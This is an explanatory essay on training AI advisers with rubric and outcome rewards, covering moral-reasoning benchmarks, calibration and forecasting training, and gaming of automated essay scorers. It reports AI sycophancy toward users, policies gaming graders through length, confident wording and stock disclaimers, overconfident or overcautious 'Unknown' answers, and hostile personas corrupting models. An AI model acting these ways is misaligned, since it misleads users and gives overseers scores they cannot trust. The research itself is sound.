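The 81.1% may be less impressive than it looks, because an empty response would satisfy both of the harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric. The other figures also need caution, because they come from the models' thinking, the notes a model writes before its answer, and companies release only summaries of those notes for closed models. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, but in one example its notes only planned a "balanced analysis". A plan doesn't need to contain the recommendation, so the low score may be weak evidence of what advice a user would have received.

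Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and scores had almost no correlation with results in mathematics or coding. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models spell out more steps and so meet more criteria. Their stricter score divides the raw score by length, and under it the largest model came first in four of five families. But that correction is harsh, since a model that writes twice as much needs twice the raw score to get the same corrected score.

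### Are the models or the rubrics at fault?

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar used the same dilemmas to argue that models reason about morality much better than these scores suggest. They asked the models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify the considerations but don't put all of them into one answer, and that no sensible adviser would.

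They also found fault with the human criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers and not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria. One original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward". The new version requires it to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

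The complaint about the therapist criterion is fair. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. Models asked to recover the premises or conclusions of published moral arguments at first scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. Some of the lost points had nothing to do with reasoning. For example, the grader could give a model zero for splitting a two-part claim into two correct halves. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.510 to 0.662.

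But the rewritten rubrics are a poor test of which models reason well. Three strong models went from satisfying 58.5% of the changed criteria to 96.3%, and two small ones went from 54.1% to 94.4%. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 overall on the rewritten rubrics, against 89.9 for GPT-5.4. The criteria have probably become so broad that almost any relevant paragraph satisfies them, since graders readily credit an answer for being on topic. The alternative, that moral reasoning is so easy that model size hardly matters, seems less likely.

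The 44% figure is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges that Zhu and Lazar compared, and it failed about 31% of model-written criteria too. All three judges agreed in failing only 23.8% of a sample of human-written criteria. The experts had also been told to make each criterion highly specific to its case, which makes the rule about generality harder to meet.

The rubric-writing result has a related weakness, because capturing considerations does not by itself show good moral reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller still, captured 81.2% of the human content, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.6, but its own answers scored only 54.4%.

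A rubric can list considerations without weighing them. For the dementia case, it can include both the father's claim to know and the brother's fear of distressing him without specifying which should prevail. Even the original scoring requires little weighing. In the Himalayan rubric, only three criteria, worth 8 of the 51 points, require an answer to weigh values against each other, justify its conclusion, or check that the conclusion fits the values. An answer that listed everything else, avoided the two penalties and stated a conclusion without justifying it would score 43 out of 51, or 84%.

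Zhu and Lazar claim some support for the models' ability to weigh considerations, but concede that rubrics of this kind can't test whether the recommendation is coherent. Their results are good evidence against a pessimistic reading of *MoReBench*, but much weaker evidence for an optimistic one.

Their comparison is still useful to anyone writing rubrics. On 100 dilemmas that they chose to favor the human side, rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 points missing from the human rubrics, which had 2,542 points missing from the models'. Longer lists explain part of this difference. GPT-5.4 had the most lopsided ratio of unique points, and in a separate sample it wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with 23 for the humans. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the humans and still had 1.6 unique points for each unique human point.

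The human and model rubrics also missed different points. In a dilemma about whether a music journalist should write a tribute to a band after allegations against its singer, only the model's rubric mentioned the journalist's bias as a lifelong fan, and only the human rubric mentioned the other band members, who may be blameless. Many of the models' extra points concerned the form of an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, while a larger share of the humans' extra points concerned consequences.

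### Coherence and competence

A rubric could reward coherence directly, but coherent moral reasoning is hard to define. One idea is that an adviser should stick to a single ethical theory. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested this by tracking which theory dominated each step of a model's reasoning. One step might rely on Kantian ethics, which rests on duties, and the next on utilitarianism, which compares overall benefit and harm. In three models, the dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

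An automated scorer found that most of these changes lacked an explicit justification, but human annotators called the changes logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring a single theory lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models reasoned in set steps. People also draw on several kinds of moral reason at once, so rewarding a model for sticking to one theory would probably make its advice worse.

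Even coherent advice may not come from understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). A model that has read thousands of discussions of dementia and honesty could answer the woman's question well by imitating them.

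Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the authors, explained how to test for the difference in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Researchers can write cases that models haven't seen and change one detail at a time. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. In the dementia case, the advice should change if the father once said he would never want to know, but not if the appointment was in spring. Existing models sometimes fail simpler tests. In one study the authors cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or open-ended.

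Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. This is their answer to the objection that the woman needs good advice, whatever produced it. The argument has more force when a rubric supplies the reward, because training then raises rubric scores whether or not the model becomes more competent. A developer could instead build pairs of cases into the training data and reward the policy for responding only to the details that matter, but someone would still have to decide which details those are.

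### Advice that sides with the user

People who ask for moral advice usually tell their own side of the story. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, which includes more than agreeing with false statements. A model can reassure users when they should reconsider, give advice so indirect that it says nothing unwelcome, or accept an account of events that it should question.

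Cheng and colleagues tested eight models on real requests for advice and compared them with human replies. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average. Validation is often kind, so this figure is not an error rate, but flattering advice can reinforce harmful beliefs and behavior. The researchers also found that datasets of human preferences, which developers use in training, implicitly reward sycophantic replies. Switching to a written rubric might avoid this, but only if a criterion covers sycophancy and the grader doesn't reward it too.

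A particularly useful test presents a model with the same conflict from each side. For example, one prompt may come from a woman who wants to disclose a diagnosis, and another from her brother, who wants to conceal it. If the model's advice supports whichever sibling is asking, the model has no independent view of the conflict. The test can detect this without anyone deciding which sibling is right.

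### Google DeepMind's tournament of arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, October 2026) directly tested whether a policy that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. The researchers trained a small open model, Gemma-4 4B, on dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*.

A larger model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas and expressed each as a situation *P* and two duties, *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>. A logic program then checked that *P* is compatible with each duty alone but not with both together, and 156 passed. The check removes easy compromises that a policy could exploit, but also cases where compromise is the best advice, as it may be for the woman and her brother. Because the program treats duties as absolute, it can't represent one duty outweighing another.

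For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers from an assigned point of view. Besides Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, the options were virtue ethics (what a person of good character would do), care ethics (what relationships require) and social contract theory (what people could agree to). The policy then graded its own answers by comparing every pair in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. It considered 15 general qualities of argument, grouped under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (which includes answering likely objections). Only its overall preference counted toward the reward.

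If the grader's choice changed when the answers swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers estimated each answer's strength, *s*, from the results, using a model in which answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

Setting ν above 1 leaves room for ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie in the remaining third. After subtracting a penalty for answers longer than the group's average, which gives a reward *r*, they calculated the advantage as

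$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The method compared each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven but, unlike GRPO, didn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. It applied the reward directly to only the visible answer, not the thinking before it.

The grader judged human writing reasonably well. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had rated. When it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, close to the 80.4% of a 31-billion-parameter model from the same family. Where people had a strong preference, it agreed 93.3% of the time. But it made no consistent choice on a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the larger model. The larger model also agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but the researchers did not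 use it for grading during training.

The researchers then tested the policy on material it hadn't trained on: ambiguous moral choices, 1,391 requests for advice from *ELEPHANT*, and 709 fables with five possible morals each. They also tested the untrained model with four selected examples in its prompt.

| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
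| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training made the policy more decisive and its verdicts more stable, but not more willing to disagree with the person telling the story. The policy also did slightly worse on fables, the only test here with an accepted right answer. A developer who used consistency to measure sound judgment would have concluded that the training succeeded.

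The answers' language changed in the same direction, with the policy prescribing more and conceding less. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, "must" and "should" became more common, while "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. About a quarter of the rise in "must" and "should" remained after adjusting for the answers' greater length. The grader rewarded these two words more than any other feature the researchers measured. "May" and "might" also became more common overall, so the policy hadn't simply become dogmatic.

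Answers grew from about 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty compares each answer with its own group of eight, so it has no effect when all eight get longer together.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the model is both firm and compliant because a policy rewarded for verdicts has to base them on premises, and the user's own are the easiest to find. If the woman writes that her brother "just can't face the truth", the policy can build a confident case on that description without checking whether it's fair. The prompt experiment fits this explanation, since the four examples made the model the most direct and also raised its acceptance of the user's framing the most, but the researchers haven't tested the explanation itself.

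Without any training, those four examples improved consistency more than training had. Four randomly chosen examples also cut flips to 4.3%, but left sycophancy at 48.8%. With the selected examples, however, the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral choices impossible to resolve, up from 5.

The experiment doesn't show that every reward for good argument would fail this way, because it used one 4-billion-parameter policy that graded itself and ran each version of the training only once. Two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the thinking, repeated the main pattern. No run used a stronger, separate grader, and no person assessed the policy's arguments. The framing figures are less certain because they vary greatly with the grader. The larger model flagged 54.3% of the untrained model's replies and the small one flagged 5.2%, though both found an increase after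 training. The results for flips, siding with the narrator and fables don't depend on a grader.

The criteria were also about argument in general. A rubric written for each dilemma could penalize accepting a one-sided account, but nobody has tested whether this would reduce the sycophancy.

### Following a chosen framework and resisting pressure

A developer can make the task easier by choosing the moral framework in advance. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning to teach it to apply a selected framework, and reports that the model successfully applied the framework to unfamiliar scenarios. Fixing the framework helps with grading because a utilitarian answer can be right or wrong by utilitarian standards. But applying a given moral view is a different skill from helping someone who is unsure which view to take. According to De Kuthy Meurers and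 colleagues, earlier work of this kind also based its rewards on keywords and fixed rules, which a model may be able to satisfy without reasoning well.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether moral training holds up under pressure. Singh trained policies on a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. One version of the reward added credit for moral actions, and another used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score moral reasoning. Singh then gave the policies 30 scenarios, with and without instructions to adopt a hostile persona, and scored their choices from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults.

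For Gemma-2-27B, the hostile personas raised the average fault score by 0.162 before training and by 0.031 after training on reasoning. After training on actions, the increase was 0.032, so grading the reasoning added no measurable benefit here. In a further test with 205 scenarios, a policy trained with hostile personas also resisted them much better, but only if its reward had moral content; random rewards didn't help. Even policies trained with moral rewards remained vulnerable when the persona was a named fictional character.

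The 27-billion-parameter model became harder to corrupt, but its accuracy on ETHICS, a set of everyday moral judgments, fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. The fall was the same with either moral reward. It didn't occur in the two smaller models, so it may not be a general effect of moral training. An evaluation that tested only resistance to corruption or only everyday moral judgment would have missed one of these changes.

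Singh didn't check the reasoning grader against human judgments. The grader gave a 2-billion-parameter model nearly the same score every time, and Singh suspects that a model this small learns to talk morally without acting differently.

### Whose ethics the rubric encodes

Every moral rubric reflects someone's view of what matters. About 89% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and 74% were men. Reviewers were told to remove any criterion that assumes a claim many moral philosophers reject. This rule keeps out views peculiar to one expert, but it makes philosophers' opinion the standard for what counts as controversial.

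Even a rubric that accepts either conclusion reflects a moral position. The Himalayan rubric subtracts 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. A mountain guide who always turns back when a climber becomes confused could lose those points for stating that rule, though it may be wiser than relying on tired people to weigh the options carefully at high altitude. McDowell's doubt that virtue can be codified applies equally to the penalty and the guide's rule, since neither will suit every case.

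*Governing AI through character*, a sociological study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral languages and disagreements into a portable principle, score or ordered list. Compression makes training possible because it lets a developer rank examples and count behavior. It also gives power to whoever chooses the principles, labels and thresholds. In the dementia case, someone who wrote a rubric with 3 points for the father's right to know and 1 for the family's wish to protect him would settle most of the argument before the policy produced a response.

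Pluralist rubrics are meant to leave more of that argument open. The main *MoReBench* rubrics do not name any moral theory, and an additional set of 150 dilemmas has separate rubrics for five theories. The models scored 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but only 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would accept. So a user who prefers virtue ethics may get weaker help. All five theories are Western, as were the five in the DeepMind tournament. Haas and colleagues propose a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures, which would cover a wider range of moral views but would not determine how to combine the results.

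Combining rubrics is a moral choice as well as a technical one. Suppose a developer writes one rubric for the dementia case that puts the father's right to know first, and another that treats the diagnosis as a matter for the whole family. An answer that tells the woman to inform him today scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second. An answer that suggests she and her brother ask him together how much he wants to know scores 0.6 on both. Both answers average 0.6. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the joint conversation gets 0.6 and immediate disclosure gets 0.2. If the reward is an average that gives slightly more weight to the first rubric, immediate disclosure scores higher.

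GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to adopt a rule for handling the disagreement. An and Du's method could let users choose the framework, which would avoid imposing one rule on everybody. But the woman hasn't chosen a framework, and her brother might choose a different one than she would.

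## Training epistemic caution

Whatever values a rubric rewards, the policy also has to learn how much to claim. Suppose the charity director asks whether the funder will renew the grant. An adviser could say there is a 60% chance, decline to guess, ask what the funder said at the last review, or remark that funding decisions are always hard to predict. People call all four responses caution, but a developer needs different evidence to reward each one.

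| Behavior | What a grader can see in one answer | What else the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stating calibrated confidence | Whether the answer gives a probability | Many forecasts with known outcomes |
| Declining to answer | Whether it declines | Whether the question was answerable, or how often the policy's guesses are right |
| Asking for missing facts | Whether it asks for the fact that the rubric names | A rubric writer who noticed the gap |
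| Hedging in tone | How much it hedges | How strong the evidence is for each claim |

Rubrics are best suited to rewarding requests for missing facts, as the charity rubric does with its 4 points for naming the grant, and worst suited to rewarding calibration. An adviser who says 90% may be well calibrated even if the event doesn't happen, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. But if only 12 of 20 independent 90% forecasts come true, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated adviser would do that badly in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20.

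### The Brier score

The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the adviser believes the event has probability *p*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The adviser's answer doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule. An adviser who believes there is a 60% chance of renewal expects a loss of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.33 by saying 90%. Both answers can get full marks on the criterion "expresses uncertainty", since neither is stated as certain.

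The score also penalizes excessive caution. An adviser who believes a claim is 90% likely but says 60% has an expected loss of 0.18 instead of 0.09. The extra 0.09 is the same as for overstating confidence by 30 percentage points.

Researchers usually also report the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps. This measure alone isn't enough. If 19% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 19% every time has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish calibration from sensitivity, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

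### Rewarding honest confidence

Training on questions with an answer key usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the policy learns to guess. It doesn't learn to say that it is guessing, because saying so doesn't change the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the policy state its confidence *q* after each answer:

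$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. The Brier penalty wouldn't work alone, because a policy could score perfectly by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

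Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error |
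|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, to 0.21. That is still a large error, and the policy sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

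Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. A rubric that rewards careful discussion of uncertainty would therefore reward something that reduces error less than RLCR training does. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

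### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting is closer to advice than trivia is, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence about events it can't look up. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events, and used the Brier score as the penalty. Their best system averaged seven forecasts per question and scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Its calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089.

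Standard GRPO can undo the Brier score's incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a group contains two forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores slightly better. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores much worse. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which erases this difference in size. The 100% forecast then gets an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, an average of +0.8, so training pushes the policy toward false certainty. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.005, so training favors the honest 90% forecast.

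In the runs, 39.3% of forecasts under standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this to 7.9%, though some answers then turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model making extreme forecasts has probably stopped searching and reasoning properly.

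Several later projects dropped the division as well. For example, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points instead of 7, which means that much of the improvement depended on having good evidence.

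*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) let the policy run its own searches during training. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it ran fewer searches. Its Brier score of 0.254 was better than those of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, better than all five. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded any that were nearly settled according to market prices and had hidden those prices from the models, but even so, better calibration didn't make the forecasts useful in this experiment.

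Training on past events also requires hiding their outcomes. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasting remains the best strategy as long as no information about outcomes leaks into training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models write forecasting questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions selected contained the answer. Training without removing these leaks made the policy worse at forecasting.

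Even with clean data, each question has only one outcome. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model based on that outcome can teach it to rationalize whatever happened. Averaged over many questions, the reward favors honest probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasons for them.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

In several comparisons, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. People still held the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

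The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or machine, reliably beat the market prices they had been given. Parity on those questions may partly reflect how well both groups used market prices that were already good forecasts.

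de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. When he wrote in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. They took the top two places when it ended in September, AFP reported.

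These results don't show that calibration training made the systems accurate. The leading system on ForecastBench combines several models with an elaborate search process, and Mantic beat most professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Cup without any fine-tuning. The questions also concern public events with plenty of news coverage, which a small charity's grant renewal won't have.

### The price of "I don't know"

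A developer can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*k* and declining scores 0, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% when *k* = 1 and 75% when *k* = 3. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

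Rubrics can create the same incentive even without an answer key. A model that declines to answer misses every content criterion, and these usually carry most of the weight. Citing the AbstentionBench test, Damani and colleagues report that training in reasoning often made models worse at declining when they should.

A poorly chosen reward can also teach a policy to give up too easily. Chandak and colleagues trained one version of their forecaster with a "Brier only" reward, which uses the same formula as RLCR. On open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under the *p*² formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, which helps explain why. Adding another point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11 and leaves the incentive for honest confidence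 unchanged. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

Afifi and colleagues gave their policy a reward of 0.55 for declining to answer and 1 minus the Brier score for a forecast. A forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the outcome, so the policy could always earn more by answering, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. If declining had earned 0.80, it would have been the better choice whenever the policy's best estimate was between about 28% and 72%.

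A model's rate of declining partly reflects a penalty its developer chose. For advice, that penalty should depend on what the user stands to lose. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that says "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, which sends the case to a clinician. Declining does more harm when the user has nobody else to ask.

### Disclaimers and over-hedging

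If a rubric gives points for acknowledging uncertainty, the policy can earn them with a stock disclaimer. Once every answer ends with the same disclaimer, readers learn nothing from it. The charity director can't tell that the grant is uncertain but the twelve-month figure isn't.

Over-hedging can also lead her to the wrong decision. Suppose the second site would help 100 more families if the funder renews the grant, but 300 families would lose their existing service if it doesn't. Expanding is then worthwhile if the chance of renewal is above 75%. An adviser who believes the chance is 90% but says 60% to be safe would talk her out of a plan with an expected net gain of 60 families served.

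The man who wants to stop taking his cholesterol drug faces a similar risk. If the adviser qualifies every sentence, the clearest claim the man has read may still be the one in the study of forty patients. The adviser needs to tell him plainly that a study this small is no reason to stop, and explain what remains uncertain.

Chandak and colleagues' "Unknown" answers are the closest measured example of over-caution, but they concern forecasts rather than advice. The reward doesn't always increase caution, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' policy made fewer concessions after training on moral arguments. A developer could test for too much or too little caution by changing the evidence. For example, the adviser's confidence should change if the man's study had forty thousand patients instead of forty. A grader can check this by comparing the two answers, although it can't judge the calibration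 of either answer on its own.

### Combining outcomes with rubrics

The obvious design is to score answers against outcomes where questions resolve and use rubrics for the rest. The policy could train on past forecasting questions with a Brier penalty, and on requests for advice with a rubric that rewards asking for missing facts and penalizes blanket disclaimers. This seems better than using one rubric line for every kind of caution, because each kind gets a suitable reward.

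The two rewards can interfere when they apply to the same answer. Suppose a developer combines the Brier penalty with a charity rubric score out of 24. Saying 90% instead of an honest 60% raises the average penalty by 0.09. If the grader finds 90% more decisive and awards a 3-point criterion for it, the reward rises by 3/24, or 0.125, which outweighs the extra penalty and teaches the policy to overclaim. The formatting reward in *AlphaBet* avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how high the forecast is. A developer could get similar protection by hiding the stated probabilities from the rubric grader, though the grader might still reward confident prose.

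A deeper difficulty is the assumption that calibration learned on questions that are eventually settled will carry over to questions that never are. RLCR's results on unfamiliar questions support this assumption, as does Chandak and colleagues' finding that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on tests of facts, science and general knowledge. Carl Shulman's plan to carry training methods from checkable to uncheckable questions needs a similar assumption.

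They also checked whether predicted probabilities for events up to 2028, whose outcomes nobody knew yet, were consistent with each other. Their paper reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but *OpenForecaster*, their post about the project, gives 15% and 4%. The post also reports that consistency got worse, by 46% and 37%, on negation, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.

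The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), in which Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. On topics left out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, which looks like a success.

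On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. But on more distant questions, it followed their consistency, meaning how strongly they favored one option, whether right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often highly confident when it reliably chose the same wrong answer. An adviser trained this way might be appropriately unsure when its views are divided, but have no sign that a firmly held view is mistaken.

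The study used direct training on accuracy rather than reinforcement learning, and its models couldn't reason before giving their confidence. RLCR's models could, which may help their calibration transfer more widely. Liu and colleagues leave open whether this self-knowledge is a general skill or specific to each task.

Developers can reduce the uncertainty by leaving whole fields out of training and measuring how quickly calibration worsens as questions become less familiar. This test requires fields with known answers. When the woman asks whether she owes her father the truth, an adviser can say it is 60% sure, but there is no record of right and wrong answers to check that figure against.

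## Testing whether a gain is judgment or style

Without a record of right answers, a developer often has only the grader's score as evidence of improvement. Suppose an adviser's score on new questions like the charity director's rises from 52 to 64 out of 100 after training. Its judgment may have improved, or it may only have learned a writing style that the grader scores highly.

### The surface-style argument

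The case for doubting those 12 points has three premises:

1. Graders respond partly to surface features, such as length, confidence and stock phrases.
2. Training amplifies whatever raises the score.
3. Surface features are easier to change than judgment.

If all three are true, the score would probably have risen whether or not judgment improved, so the rise is weak evidence that it did. Bayes' rule shows how weak. Let *J* mean that judgment improved:

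$$\frac{P(J \mid \text{rise})}{P(\text{not } J \mid \text{rise})} = \frac{P(\text{rise} \mid J)}{P(\text{rise} \mid \text{not } J)} \times \frac{P(J)}{P(\text{not } J)}$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that training improves judgment. If scores rise in 95% of runs that improve judgment and in 80% of runs that don't, a rise should increase the developer's estimate only to 34%. A better test might be one that an adviser passes 80% of the time if its judgment has improved and 20% of the time if it hasn't. Passing that test should increase the estimate from 30% to 63%.

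The argument shows that we can't tell from the score whether judgment improved, not that judgment stayed the same. Its first two premises have a long history in the machine scoring of essays.

### What essay-scoring machines rewarded

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't judge a writer's choice of words. But it could count the words that weren't on a list of common ones, and Page expected better writers to use more of these less common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the method has hardly changed since. He mainly criticizes e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) that helps mark the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. E-rater measured vocabulary by how long and rare the words were, organization by the number of sections in the essay, and development by the average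 length of those sections. A formula fitted to human scores determined how much each measure counted.

These measures predict human scores because good writers tend to write more in a limited time and know more words. Perelman compares them to the bookshelves in someone's house. A person with many books is probably well read, but anyone can buy books without reading them.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates met once a week for four weeks to write BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into fluent nonsense. One of its essays includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to the GRE's online practice service, and 16 got the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the limit of 1,000. A supporter of machine scoring reported that several early programs gave Lincoln's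 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

ETS responded by building a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 nonsense essays with BABEL and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. In testing, their detector separated BABEL essays from real ones without error. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 other exam essays, and human raters had given all but one of those 90 a 1 or lower. (The abstract's figure of 76 covers only one of the five exam tasks.) Cahill and colleagues also point out that students are unlikely to write like BABEL in an exam, and that ETS sends an essay to more human raters when e-rater's score is far from the first human rater's.

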